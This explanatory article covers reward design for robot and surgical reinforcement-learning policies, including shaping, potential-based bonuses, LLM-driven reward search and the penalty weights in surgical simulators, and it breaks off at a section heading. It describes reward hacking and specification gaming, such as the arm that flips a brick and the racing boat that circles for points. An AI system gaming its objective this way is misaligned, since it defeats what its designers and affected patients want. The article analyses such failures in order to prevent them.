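# Reward design for robot and surgical policies: writing the objective by hand, inferring it from demonstrations and learning it from preferences

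## What a reward function is and how robots learn from one

A reward function is a formula or model that assigns a number to the situation a robot is in, a single movement or a whole attempt at a task. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, training adjusts the robot's behavior to make the total of those numbers large. To train a robot to pick up a needle, for example, the designer defines a good attempt instead of specifying the movements, and the robot learns by trial and error which movements score well. Reward design means choosing the reward function, either by writing it by hand or by inferring it from people's demonstrations or preferences.

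The intended objective is what the designer, the surgeon or the patient wants, and the reward function may not capture it. Training optimizes the robot's behavior only for the reward function, so where the two differ, the robot can become very good at something nobody asked for. In surgery, this can injure someone.

### States, actions and returns

The standard description of the problem divides time into steps. At each step the robot is in a state, for example the positions of its joints, its instrument tip and the needle. It takes an action, such as moving the tip two millimeters to the left. The world then changes to a new state, and the reward function produces a number. A policy is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its next action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run of the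 policy.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, give the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximize as

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\pi$ is the policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, because the world and the policy may behave differently each time. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. Designers often choose a value close to 1, but *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical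 Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.80 in four of its five simulated surgical tasks, which shrinks a reward ten steps away to about a tenth of its original value.

The formula adds up rewards over time, so speed at one moment can make up for damage at another. It also averages over runs, so a rare event has little weight unless its reward or penalty is enormous.

### Two ways to train a policy

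In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, observes the result and the reward, and updates its policy so that actions with higher returns become more likely. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a given state onward, so the policy can accept a low reward now for a higher one later. Because no teacher supplies the right action, the robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. When a reward arrives late, it also has to determine which of many earlier actions led to it. Gammelli and colleagues point out that such exploration can be costly or unsafe on a physical robot, so most of it takes place in simulation.

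Imitation learning does not use a reward function. An expert, either a person or a program, performs the task, and each recording is called a demonstration. In the simplest version, behavior cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the state. Small errors accumulate because a slightly wrong movement leads to a state the expert never visited, where the next prediction is worse. One remedy is to run the learned policy, ask the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, and train again with those answers added to the data.

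A policy can predict a surgeon's actions more accurately and still control the instruments worse. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fixed sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and trained policies on the recordings. As they allowed more layers of the vision network to adapt, the error in predicting the surgeon's actions fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the body wall rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, so the percentages are rough, but the increase is clear.

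### Sparse and dense rewards

A robot receives a sparse reward only when it completes the task. Such a reward is easy to write and leaves the robot few ways to score well without doing the task, but it carries very little information. Liuchen and colleagues describe a robot that grasps a needle, lifts it and then drops it. Under a sparse reward, this attempt scores the same as one that never touched the needle, although it contains movements worth keeping.

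A dense reward gives the robot credit at every step for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the needle. Adding such terms to guide learning is called reward shaping. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), a review of 220 studies, found that dense rewards are the standard choice for automating surgical tasks, because sparse ones make long tasks very hard to explore. But dense rewards take work to design. Engineers write new terms for each task, often using data that only a simulator has, such as the needle's exact position, which a real robot has to estimate from a camera.

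Liuchen and colleagues tried something in between. They used a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text together, to identify the furthest phase the robot had reached from a storyboard of each recorded attempt and estimate when it first got there. An attempt in which the robot lifted a needle and then dropped it received 0.55 in extra credit, compared with 0.90 for full success, and the credit went to the steps around the lift. Average success over five simulated tasks was 75.2%, compared with 52.1% for a reward computed with CLIP, an older model that matches images to text. The gain over a single overall score from the same VLM was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. In that comparison, the recorded attempts came from a policy trained on a dense reward, so hand-written shaping was still used at an earlier stage.

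### The needle behind the tissue

In a hypothetical example, a robot must bring its instrument to a needle. The step that reaches the needle earns a reward of 10, and every other step earns −1, to discourage delay. The discount factor is 0.9. A direct path takes three steps but presses the instrument into soft tissue. A second path goes around the tissue and takes five steps.

| Path | Discounted rewards | Return |
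|---|---|---|
| Three steps, pressing on tissue | −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Five steps, around the tissue | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 6.561 | 3.12 |

Training favors the larger return, so the robot learns to press on the tissue. This happens without any malfunction, because the reward has no term for tissue and the returns of the two paths differ only because of their lengths.

A sparse reward would not help here, because even without the step cost, discounting puts the short path ahead, 8.1 to 6.56. A large enough penalty for pressing on tissue can reverse the order. With the step cost included and contact on the second step, a penalty of 3 leaves the short path ahead at 3.5, while a penalty of 4 lowers it to 2.6 and the robot takes the longer path. The designer had to anticipate the contact with tissue, have a way to detect it, and choose the right size for the penalty.

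Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended objective, and the needle's short path is a small example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint. The short path comes from a flawed reward. If the simulator had let the instrument pass through solid tissue, the environment would be at fault, and the simulator would need fixing. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

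Under a stricter definition, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes from Skalse and colleagues (2022), a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can lower the true reward. By that standard, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low. The practical advice is to log the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For the needle robot, that would mean recording contact force even if the reward doesn't include it.

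Two families of methods are meant to save the designer from writing the reward function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward function that the demonstrator could plausibly have been trying to maximize. Preference learning infers a reward function that agrees with judgments about which of two trajectories is better. Either can start from an existing reward function. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that keeps a hand-written reward and uses human preferences to correct it only where the reward is too high.

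### Surgical robots and how researchers test them

Most surgical robots in hospitals are teleoperated. The surgeon moves controls at a console, and the robot's arms reproduce those movements inside the patient through small incisions. The best known is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, which was used in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025, according to Yee and colleagues. The commercial machine gives outsiders little access to its motors and force data, so researchers commonly use the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the hardware that they can program themselves.

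A learned policy normally starts in simulation, where failed attempts do no damage, thousands of copies of the robot can practice at once, and researchers can easily vary the scene. In Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), the computer scientist Mathias Unberath argues that a machine that chooses its own moves needs testing across the whole range of conditions it may meet, whereas one that executes a fixed plan mainly needs to be accurate and repeatable. Results in simulation don't always carry over to real robots. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies that measured the same policy in both settings. Success rates were as much as 50 percentage points lower on the real robot, although in one case the real robot did better.

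The next stage is ex vivo tissue, meaning tissue or organs outside a living body. It stretches and tears like living tissue, but it lacks much of what makes an operation dangerous. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, lists bleeding, tissue movement, anatomical variation, anesthesia and complications among what surgery on a living body adds. Live animals come next, followed by patients.

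Yee and colleagues tested an imitation-learned policy at every stage short of patients. They compared 31 designs in a simulator, ran the best on a rabbit cadaver, retrained it on 849 demonstrations from live rabbits, and then let it operate on four others. It completed the appendectomy in three. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. The surgeon supervised throughout and pressed keys to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in, because the automatic phase detector had matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time.

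Shahid and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously in a living human. As of late 2026, surgeons control the operations in hospitals. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded 49 systems that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at the level of robot assistance, where the machine adds dexterity and the surgeon operates.

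The exceptions are machines that follow a program. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, point to lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone for an implant and systems that deliver radiation to a target in the brain. They place the lasers and the bone-milling robots at level 4 on a scale that ends at 5. Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot above level 3, so specialists disagree on how to apply the scale. Whatever their level, these machines carry out a plan that a clinician has approved.

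### Why the objective of an operation is hard to write down

Bone stays roughly in its planned position, but soft tissue shifts when an instrument touches it, and its behavior changes as a cut advances. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes a cutting policy that was accurate in a tissue simulator but sometimes became entangled or deformed the tissue when it ran on real material. A reward for staying close to a planned line is less well defined in soft tissue than in bone, because the line moves with the tissue.

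The robot also sees only part of the scene. Instruments, blood and smoke block the camera, and *Soft tissue surface deformation detection in endoscopic images* notes that heavily folded regions leave gaps in three-dimensional reconstructions. Most surgical policies rely on vision alone and don't measure force. A penalty for pressing on tissue solved the problem in the invented example, but it can't be applied if the robot can neither see nor feel the contact.

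Severe harms are rare, so they have little effect on the average return. Suppose that pressing on the tissue tears a blood vessel once in 200 attempts and the designer sets the penalty for a tear at 100. On average this lowers the short path's return by at most 0.5, which is too little to offset its lead of about 3.1. Testing may also miss the problem, since there is roughly a 60% chance that no tear occurs in 100 trials. Some methods set a hard limit on dangerous actions instead of penalizing them, but Shahid and colleagues found such explicit safety constraints in fewer than 3% of applied studies.

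Finally, much of what a patient cares about is unknown when the operation ends. An infection, or a leak where a surgeon has joined two pieces of bowel, may take days or weeks to show. Training needs a number much sooner, so designers score what they can measure at the time, such as distance to a target or minutes taken. If they waited for the real outcome, a single result weeks later would give the robot almost no indication of which actions caused the harm. The policy of Yee and colleagues made five decisions a second in live rabbits, and at that rate an hour of surgery would contain 18,000 actions.

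## A block-stacking robot that flipped the block over

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Under one faulty version of the reward, the arm learned to turn the brick upside down instead. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) mentions this failure in only part of a sentence, but it also includes the exact reward the researchers ended up with, so readers can see how small the mistake was.

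### Why the reward had several terms

The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward was 1 at every step when the first brick sat on the second, and 0 otherwise. Training on the full task with that reward made no progress, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then place it.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues note in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that finding any reward becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer or the robot has more ways to move. If a task took 20 decisions and a random choice was right half the time, the robot would succeed about once in a million attempts. Designers add dense reward terms because of this difficulty.

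Popov and colleagues compared rewards with more and more of these terms. A reward of 0.25 for lifting the brick taught the arm to grasp, but slowly. Another 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick sped up the grasping, but the arm still didn't stack. Starting with both bricks on the table, it learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the distances shrank. At each step, the full reward was

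$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if brick 1 sits on brick 2} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,r_2 & \text{if the arm has lifted brick 1} \\ 0.125 & \text{if the fingers are at brick 1} \\ 0.125\,r_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the first line that applies sets the reward. Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the form $1 - \tanh^2(w d)$, where $d$ is a distance and $w$ a constant, so they are close to 0 far away and reach 1 at zero distance. For $r_1$ the distance runs from the fingers to the brick, and for $r_2$ from the brick to its place in the stack. Holding the brick for a whole attempt could earn at most 75, and a finished stack earned 1 for every remaining step. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

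### How flipping the brick earned the reward

Popov and colleagues list three failures from the design process. In the first, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the second, it held on to the brick because placing it ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. In the third, it flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point.

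*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. Lifting the brick raises this face, but so does turning the brick over. If the two bricks are the same size, turning one over puts its bottom face about as high as it would be in a finished stack. Flipping a brick is also much easier than grasping, carrying and aligning it, so a robot learning by trial and error is likely to discover the flip first.

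Popov and colleagues place the error in the intermediate reward for grasping, while Krakovna and colleagues describe the height of the bottom face as the stated goal of the task. A separate check for a finished stack would have exposed the flip if only the intermediate reward was wrong, but the flip would have passed that check if the definition of success was wrong.

Popov and colleagues' final reward closes the loophole, though they don't describe the repair. The arm earns the lifting reward only when the brick is more than 3 cm above the table, a height they chose because the brick can reach it only if the arm is holding it. A Duplo brick is about 2 cm tall, so turning it over is not enough. For stacking, they require a point near the brick's center to be close to a target point above the other brick. The point near the center stays at about the same height when the brick turns over.

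Krakovna and colleagues would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face. The published reward has no such test and relies on the size of the permitted error to rule out an upside-down brick on top of the other one.

The roboticist Erdem Biyik gives a similar example, in which a robot arm knocked a cylinder into the air and made a fist beside it. A reward for raising the cylinder and closing the fingers near it would score that movement much like a grasp.

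### Progress bonuses and the potential rule

Dense reward terms can also fail when every measurement is correct. Suppose a gripper starts 3 cm from a brick, moves 1 cm per step and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the brick, which ends the attempt. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the gripper closer, but forgets to subtract anything for moving away. The gripper can then move in and out forever, collecting the bonus on every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a total discounted reward of 50.25, compared with 12.77 for going straight to the brick.

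Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat in the racing game *Coast Runners* that did much the same. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the brick. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

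$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

so moving away costs about as much as moving closer earns. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ remains, but the policy can't change it. The final term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, and it shrinks to zero if the attempt goes on forever. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

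| Behavior | Return with the careless bonus | Return with the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the brick | 12.77 | 12.80 |
| In and out forever | 50.25 | 3.00 |

In the second column, the bonuses for each behavior total exactly 3, the starting distance. The remaining 9.80 is the discounted reward for reaching the brick.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. The Lego reward is of this other kind because the arm earns it for staying in a place rather than for getting there. Popov and colleagues themselves warn that shaping typically changes the solution.

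Shaping that follows the potential rule does not change which policy is best under the base reward. If the base reward is the height of the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick remains the best policy, and a well-chosen potential may only help the robot discover it sooner. The proof also covers only the best possible policy, and training may produce a worse one.

Popov and colleagues found a way to do without the extra reward terms. They started attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, so some attempts began close to success. With the simplest reward, 1 for a stack and 0 otherwise, every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, which is less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. The method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

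### Tuning by hand

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people do the same. All 30 had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and more than half were PhD students.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The ten best results earned a bonus of $10.

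To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct in at least the easiest layouts. They retrained all of those participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the participant had tried and dropped did far better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031.

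This definition of overfitting is broad, because a bad result with a single algorithm was enough, and the test ignored the settings that participants had chosen. But a larger experiment without human designers supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained policies with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

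A reward tuned by hand is therefore tuned to one training setup. If a laboratory switches to a newer algorithm, or even just changes the discount factor, it can't assume that the old reward still works. Comparing two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them is also unfair.

When the food and water were in opposite corners, 16 of the 30 participants also ended up with a reward that favored a different behavior from the intended one. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Participants usually made this mistake because they scored how good each situation looked on its own and forgot that rewards add up over time. A robot's reward has many more terms than the four in this simple grid, so there is more room for the same mistake.

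Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one that can be adjusted to help learning. Another response is to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than a definition of it.

### Letting a language model write the reward

If people are bad at this, a program could do the trial and error for them, and do far more of it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) does this using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Eureka first gives the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. The model writes 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy with each one in a fast simulator and scores the policies with a fixed measure of success, such as the share of attempts that complete the task.

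The best of the 16 goes back to the model with a written summary of how each reward term and the measure of success changed during training. If a term never changes, for example, it is probably doing nothing, and the model can rescale or replace it. The model then writes 16 new versions. Each search runs for five rounds of 16, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could take 400 training runs. When they gave the model only the overall score, without the summary of individual terms, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

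Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka also improved on an expert's reward when it started from one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw.

In Eureka, only the best candidate of each round shapes the next. A later paper, *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), lets a language-model agent look through the results of every earlier candidate, including the failures, keep notes and decide what to try next. It compares the agent with Eureka and four other methods on ten tasks for a pair of simulated hands, with the same language model and 128 candidate rewards each. Average success was 91.8% for the agent, 79.2% for Eureka and 1.4% for training on success alone. On block stacking, the agent reached 81.2% and Eureka 52.9%,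 but a general-purpose program search did better than both, at 91.7%.

The gain is smaller in navigation. In *EvoNav* (2026), rewards from five language models led to success rates between 86.2% and 91.2%, compared with 84.3% for a hand-designed baseline.

### Results on real robots

Most of these figures come from simulation, and a reward that works there can fail on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write and test programs for robots, reports that a reward Eureka had found in simulation produced a policy that didn't walk on a real Go1, a four-legged robot, where its forward speed was 0.0 meters per second. Eureka's search had not varied the simulated physics or told the language model to consider safety.

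DrEureka, a 2024 successor, has the language model write the reward and choose how much to vary the simulator's physics. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that DrEureka's policies walked on a real robot without further training on it. In Eurekaverse, the language model designs progressively harder obstacle courses, and the resulting parkour skills also carried over to a real robot.

Newer systems work directly with the physical robot. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one called ENPIRE, which first uses human feedback to build tools that reset the scene, check whether an attempt succeeded and keep the robot safe. Coding agents then study real attempts and rewrite the policy or its training code. People still help define success before the automated work begins.

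Some of the clearest results on physical robots come from a related approach, in which a vision-language model scores progress from images without hand-written reward code. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used these scores to weight the data for imitation learning on two robots, with 60 trials per task.

| Task | Imitation alone | Scores from a general model | Scores from a specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
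| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Put a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The general model's scores made the robot worse at two of the four tasks, and much worse at opening the drawer. The specialized model helped on all four, but the robot still failed to open the drawer in more than a third of the trials.

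### What the search is searching for

Li and colleagues write the goal of all these searches as

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F(A(R))$$

Here $A(R)$ is the policy that training produces with the reward function $R$, and $F$ is the measure of success. The search can change $R$ freely, but $F$ stays fixed. If $F$ were the height of the brick's bottom face, a good search would find the reward function that trains the robot to flip the brick most reliably.

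In the Lego case as Popov and colleagues describe it, automated search would probably have helped. Success meant that one brick sat on the other, so flipping would have scored zero and the search would have rejected the faulty reward. This is an advantage over tuning by hand. The measure of success can be as simple as a sparse reward because it doesn't have to guide learning.

Ma and colleagues' measure can still leave out things people care about, and they acknowledge that it "may not fully align with human intent". To test this, they compared two versions of a simulated running humanoid, one produced by the usual search and one produced with a person describing in words what to improve. The second ran a little more slowly, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it, and the researchers judged its gait safer and more stable.

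*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in manipulation tasks. Policies from earlier automated methods often reached the goal but ignored instructions about how to get there. The paper's system uses a vision-language model to review the attempts and revise the reward code. On a set of humanoid tasks, its policies scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for policies from a version of Eureka that received only numerical feedback, although both completed tasks about equally often. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave those scores, so the result depends on how accurately it scores robot behavior.

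*SEES* (2026) has a language model write the test for success as well. It evaluates those tests by comparing them with the official ones in a simulation benchmark, which isn't possible for a new task because it has no official test.

Automated search thus removes much of the work of shaping and many of its errors, but the measure of success can still be wrong. Such flaws matter more as the search improves. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, and trying hundreds of reward functions against one measure makes finding a loophole more likely. A good measure for stacking bricks fits in a line or two of code, but one for suturing would also have to quantify tissue damage.

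## Hand-written rewards for suturing and the price they put on harm

A stitch seems well suited to a hand-written reward because a program can measure whether the needle enters the tissue at one marked point, follows an arc and comes out at another. In *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method*, Mussin, Ou and Tavakoli (2026) built a simulator for training with such rewards and published the reward formula they used for each phase of the stitch.

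### A reward for one stitch

The simulator represents the thread as a chain of particles and the tissue as a soft block made of many small points, each with its own velocity, stress and deformation. The needle and thread push and drag on the tissue, and the tissue pushes back. Every 0.08 seconds the policy receives a camera image and the needle's exact position and orientation, and chooses the next movement.

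Mussin and colleagues simplified the task considerably. The needle itself is the agent, moving under its own power in a single plane, and the scene contains no robot. The task leaves out picking up the needle, releasing it and gripping it again on the far side, and tying a knot.

During insertion, the reward at each step is

$$r^{(1)} = -w_e\,d_{\text{entry}} + b_e\,I_{\text{entry}}$$

where $d_{\text{entry}}$ is the distance from the needle's tip to the entry marker, and $I_{\text{entry}}$ is 1 when the tip reaches the marker and 0 otherwise. The policy loses less as it gets closer and earns the bonus $b_e$ on arrival. Once the needle is in the tissue, the reward becomes

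$$r^{(2)} = w_\theta\,\theta + \frac{w_x}{d_{\text{exit}}} + b_x\,I_{\text{exit}} - w_T\,\lVert v\rVert$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle the tip has turned through around the center of the needle's arc, $d_{\text{exit}}$ is the distance to the exit marker, and $v$ is the speed at which the needle slides instead of rotating. The text beside the formula describes minimizing $\theta$, but the formula rewards increasing it. The angle is zero at the entry point and grows as the tip moves along the arc, so the sign in the formula is the one that drives the needle forward.

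For extraction there is only a bonus at the end:

$$r^{(3)} = b_n\,I_{\text{finished}}$$

Mussin and colleagues set all seven weights and bonuses by hand and don't give their values, although these determine what the policy learns. Until extraction begins, the policy gets a reward at every decision for being close to the exit. With their discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 per decision for waiting there indefinitely adds up to 20. If the bonuses for coming out and finishing are worth less than that, the best policy is to leave the needle in the tissue, which is the same problem that kept the Lego arm from releasing its brick.

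The trained policy usually finished the task. The needle entered within one marker's width of the target in 80 of 100 test runs and exited with the same accuracy in 68. Mussin and colleagues attribute the lower exit figure to the needle being hidden from the camera inside the tissue. They present the task as a check that the simulator can support training, so they left some things out of the reward on purpose.

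### Prices in other surgical simulators

Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2023) publish the reward weights for *LapGym*, a set of 12 simulated tasks based on exercises for surgeons in training. Each reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities, and users can change the default weights. Dividing the reward for success by the penalty for a mistake gives the number of mistakes that cancel one success.

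| Task | Mistake | Penalty | Reward for success | Mistakes that cancel a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate a flap of tissue from a board | Cutting the healthy flap | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| Lift the gallbladder and cut beside it | Touching the liver with the cutting hook | 0.1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Find a point on an organ with a movable camera | Hitting something with the hook | 0.001 | 100 | 100,000 |
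| Put a soft ring on a peg | Dropping the ring | 30 | 50 | 1.7 |

The reward for success is 50 in both the flap task and the ring task, but the penalty for dropping the ring is 300 times the penalty for cutting healthy tissue. Scheikl and colleagues describe the weights as reasonable defaults and didn't try to tune them exhaustively. The weights were meant to help algorithms learn, not to rank injuries, but a policy trained on them will still learn that ranking.

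The discount factor further weakens the deterrent against cutting healthy tissue. In LapGym's experiments it is 0.995, so finishing the flap task one step (a tenth of a second) sooner raises the value of the 50-point reward by up to 0.25, while the penalty for a cut into the flap is 0.1. Leaving the other terms aside, a policy within about 180 steps of finishing earns a higher discounted return by cutting through healthy tissue whenever that saves a single step.

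Nine of the ten tasks in Xu, Li and colleagues' *SurRoL* (2021) have no penalty for harm. The robot receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, such as placing its tip just above a needle, so the best policy is the quickest one, regardless of what it touches on the way. The tenth task, keeping a camera on a moving target, has a dense reward that falls as the target drifts from the center of the image and as the camera tilts.

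Newer work also sets these weights by experiment. *A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation* (2026) describes a policy that steers a thin wire through blood vessels. Its designers made the success bonus large enough to outweigh all the step penalties combined. This clearly rewards finishing the task, but if a designer penalizes harm at each step under the same rule, the penalties for harm can never outweigh the bonus for success.

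### What the rewards leave out

The suturing reward has no term for force on the tissue, even though the simulator calculates the stress at every point of the block. The closest substitute is the penalty for sliding the needle sideways. LapGym's gallbladder task does penalize force, at 0.003 per unit.

Two other papers show that designers can include force in the objective. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) describes a controller that pulls tissue aside to expose what lies behind it, with a penalty that applies only when the estimated force exceeds what the tissue can safely withstand. In *Hybrid Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Sensorless, High-Precision Force Regulation* (2026), a simulated gripper loses reward as its grip force moves away from 12.57 newtons, and the attempt ends if the error exceeds 2.5 newtons. That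 force is the grip on a needle, though, and a gripper can hold a needle with the right force while pushing it into the wrong place.

None of the rewards in the suturing simulator, LapGym or SurRoL has a term for bleeding. Scheikl and colleagues explain that damage to the liver causes bleeding, which obscures the view and prolongs the operation, but their reward penalizes touching the liver regardless of how much damage the contact does. A bleeding penalty would also have to come soon after the mistake. With the suturing policy's discount factor and 12.5 decisions a second, a penalty that arrives ten seconds later shrinks to less than 0.2% of its size.

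Damage outside the camera's view is easier to include in the reward in simulation than in an operating room, because the software can detect a collision anywhere in the scene. LapGym penalizes these collisions in its movable-camera task, where the hook can drift out of view among the organs. But each collision subtracts only 0.001, so touching something at all 500 steps of an attempt subtracts 0.5, while success adds 100. The software also can't detect damage to anything that isn't modeled. The suturing scene, for example, has a block of tissue on a flat surface and no vessel behind it for the needle to hit.

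The suturing reward judges the quality of the result only by where the needle goes in and comes out. It has no term for how tightly the thread pulls or whether the stitch would hold, and the task ends before the knot. LapGym's cutting task comes closer to scoring quality, with a penalty of 0.1 for cutting outside the marked line, but it counts as complete once the scissors have cut 85% of the line.

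### Why dense rewards read the simulator's state

To calculate the suturing reward, a program needs the distance from the needle's tip to a marker and the angle of the tip around the needle's center. A simulator has these numbers because it generated the scene, but in a patient the tip disappears from view as soon as the stitch begins.

The rest of the scene is hard to measure too. Lin, Li and Au (2025), in *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots*, point out that the gripper and its target together fill only about 1% of a typical surgical image. The robot's joint readings are also inaccurate, because of sensor errors and slack in the da Vinci's mechanism. Soft tissue is even harder to measure, since no short list of coordinates describes its shape well. In LapGym's flap task, policies that received the instrument's state and the positions of 10 points on the flap and 10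 on the connective tissue succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with about 60% for policies that received camera images.

Those image-based policies still learned from a reward that used the simulator's exact state. This is common, and it works because a policy needs the reward only while it is learning. But a real robot that can't calculate its reward can't use it to keep learning or to check whether it is still doing well.

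If the policy itself needs exact positions, someone has to supply them. In *ORBIT-Surgical*, Yu, Moghani and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation to lift a suture needle and then ran it on a da Vinci Research Kit. They measured the needle's starting position by hand and entered it into the program. The robot lifted the needle in 10 of 20 trials, and Yu and colleagues attributed the failures to cable stretch, which their simulator doesn't model.

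Lin and colleagues avoided dense rewards for this reason. Their grasping policy earns 1 for a successful grasp and loses 0.1 for a failed one, 0.001 for each ordinary step, and 0.01 for each step on which the gripper tries to leave its workspace or drops too low beside the object. It succeeded in 65% of trials, both on artificial models and on a pig's stomach. Its reward is far simpler than LapGym's, but it still assigns a dangerous movement a fixed penalty, one hundredth of the reward for a successful grasp.

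### The crash rate a driving reward accepts

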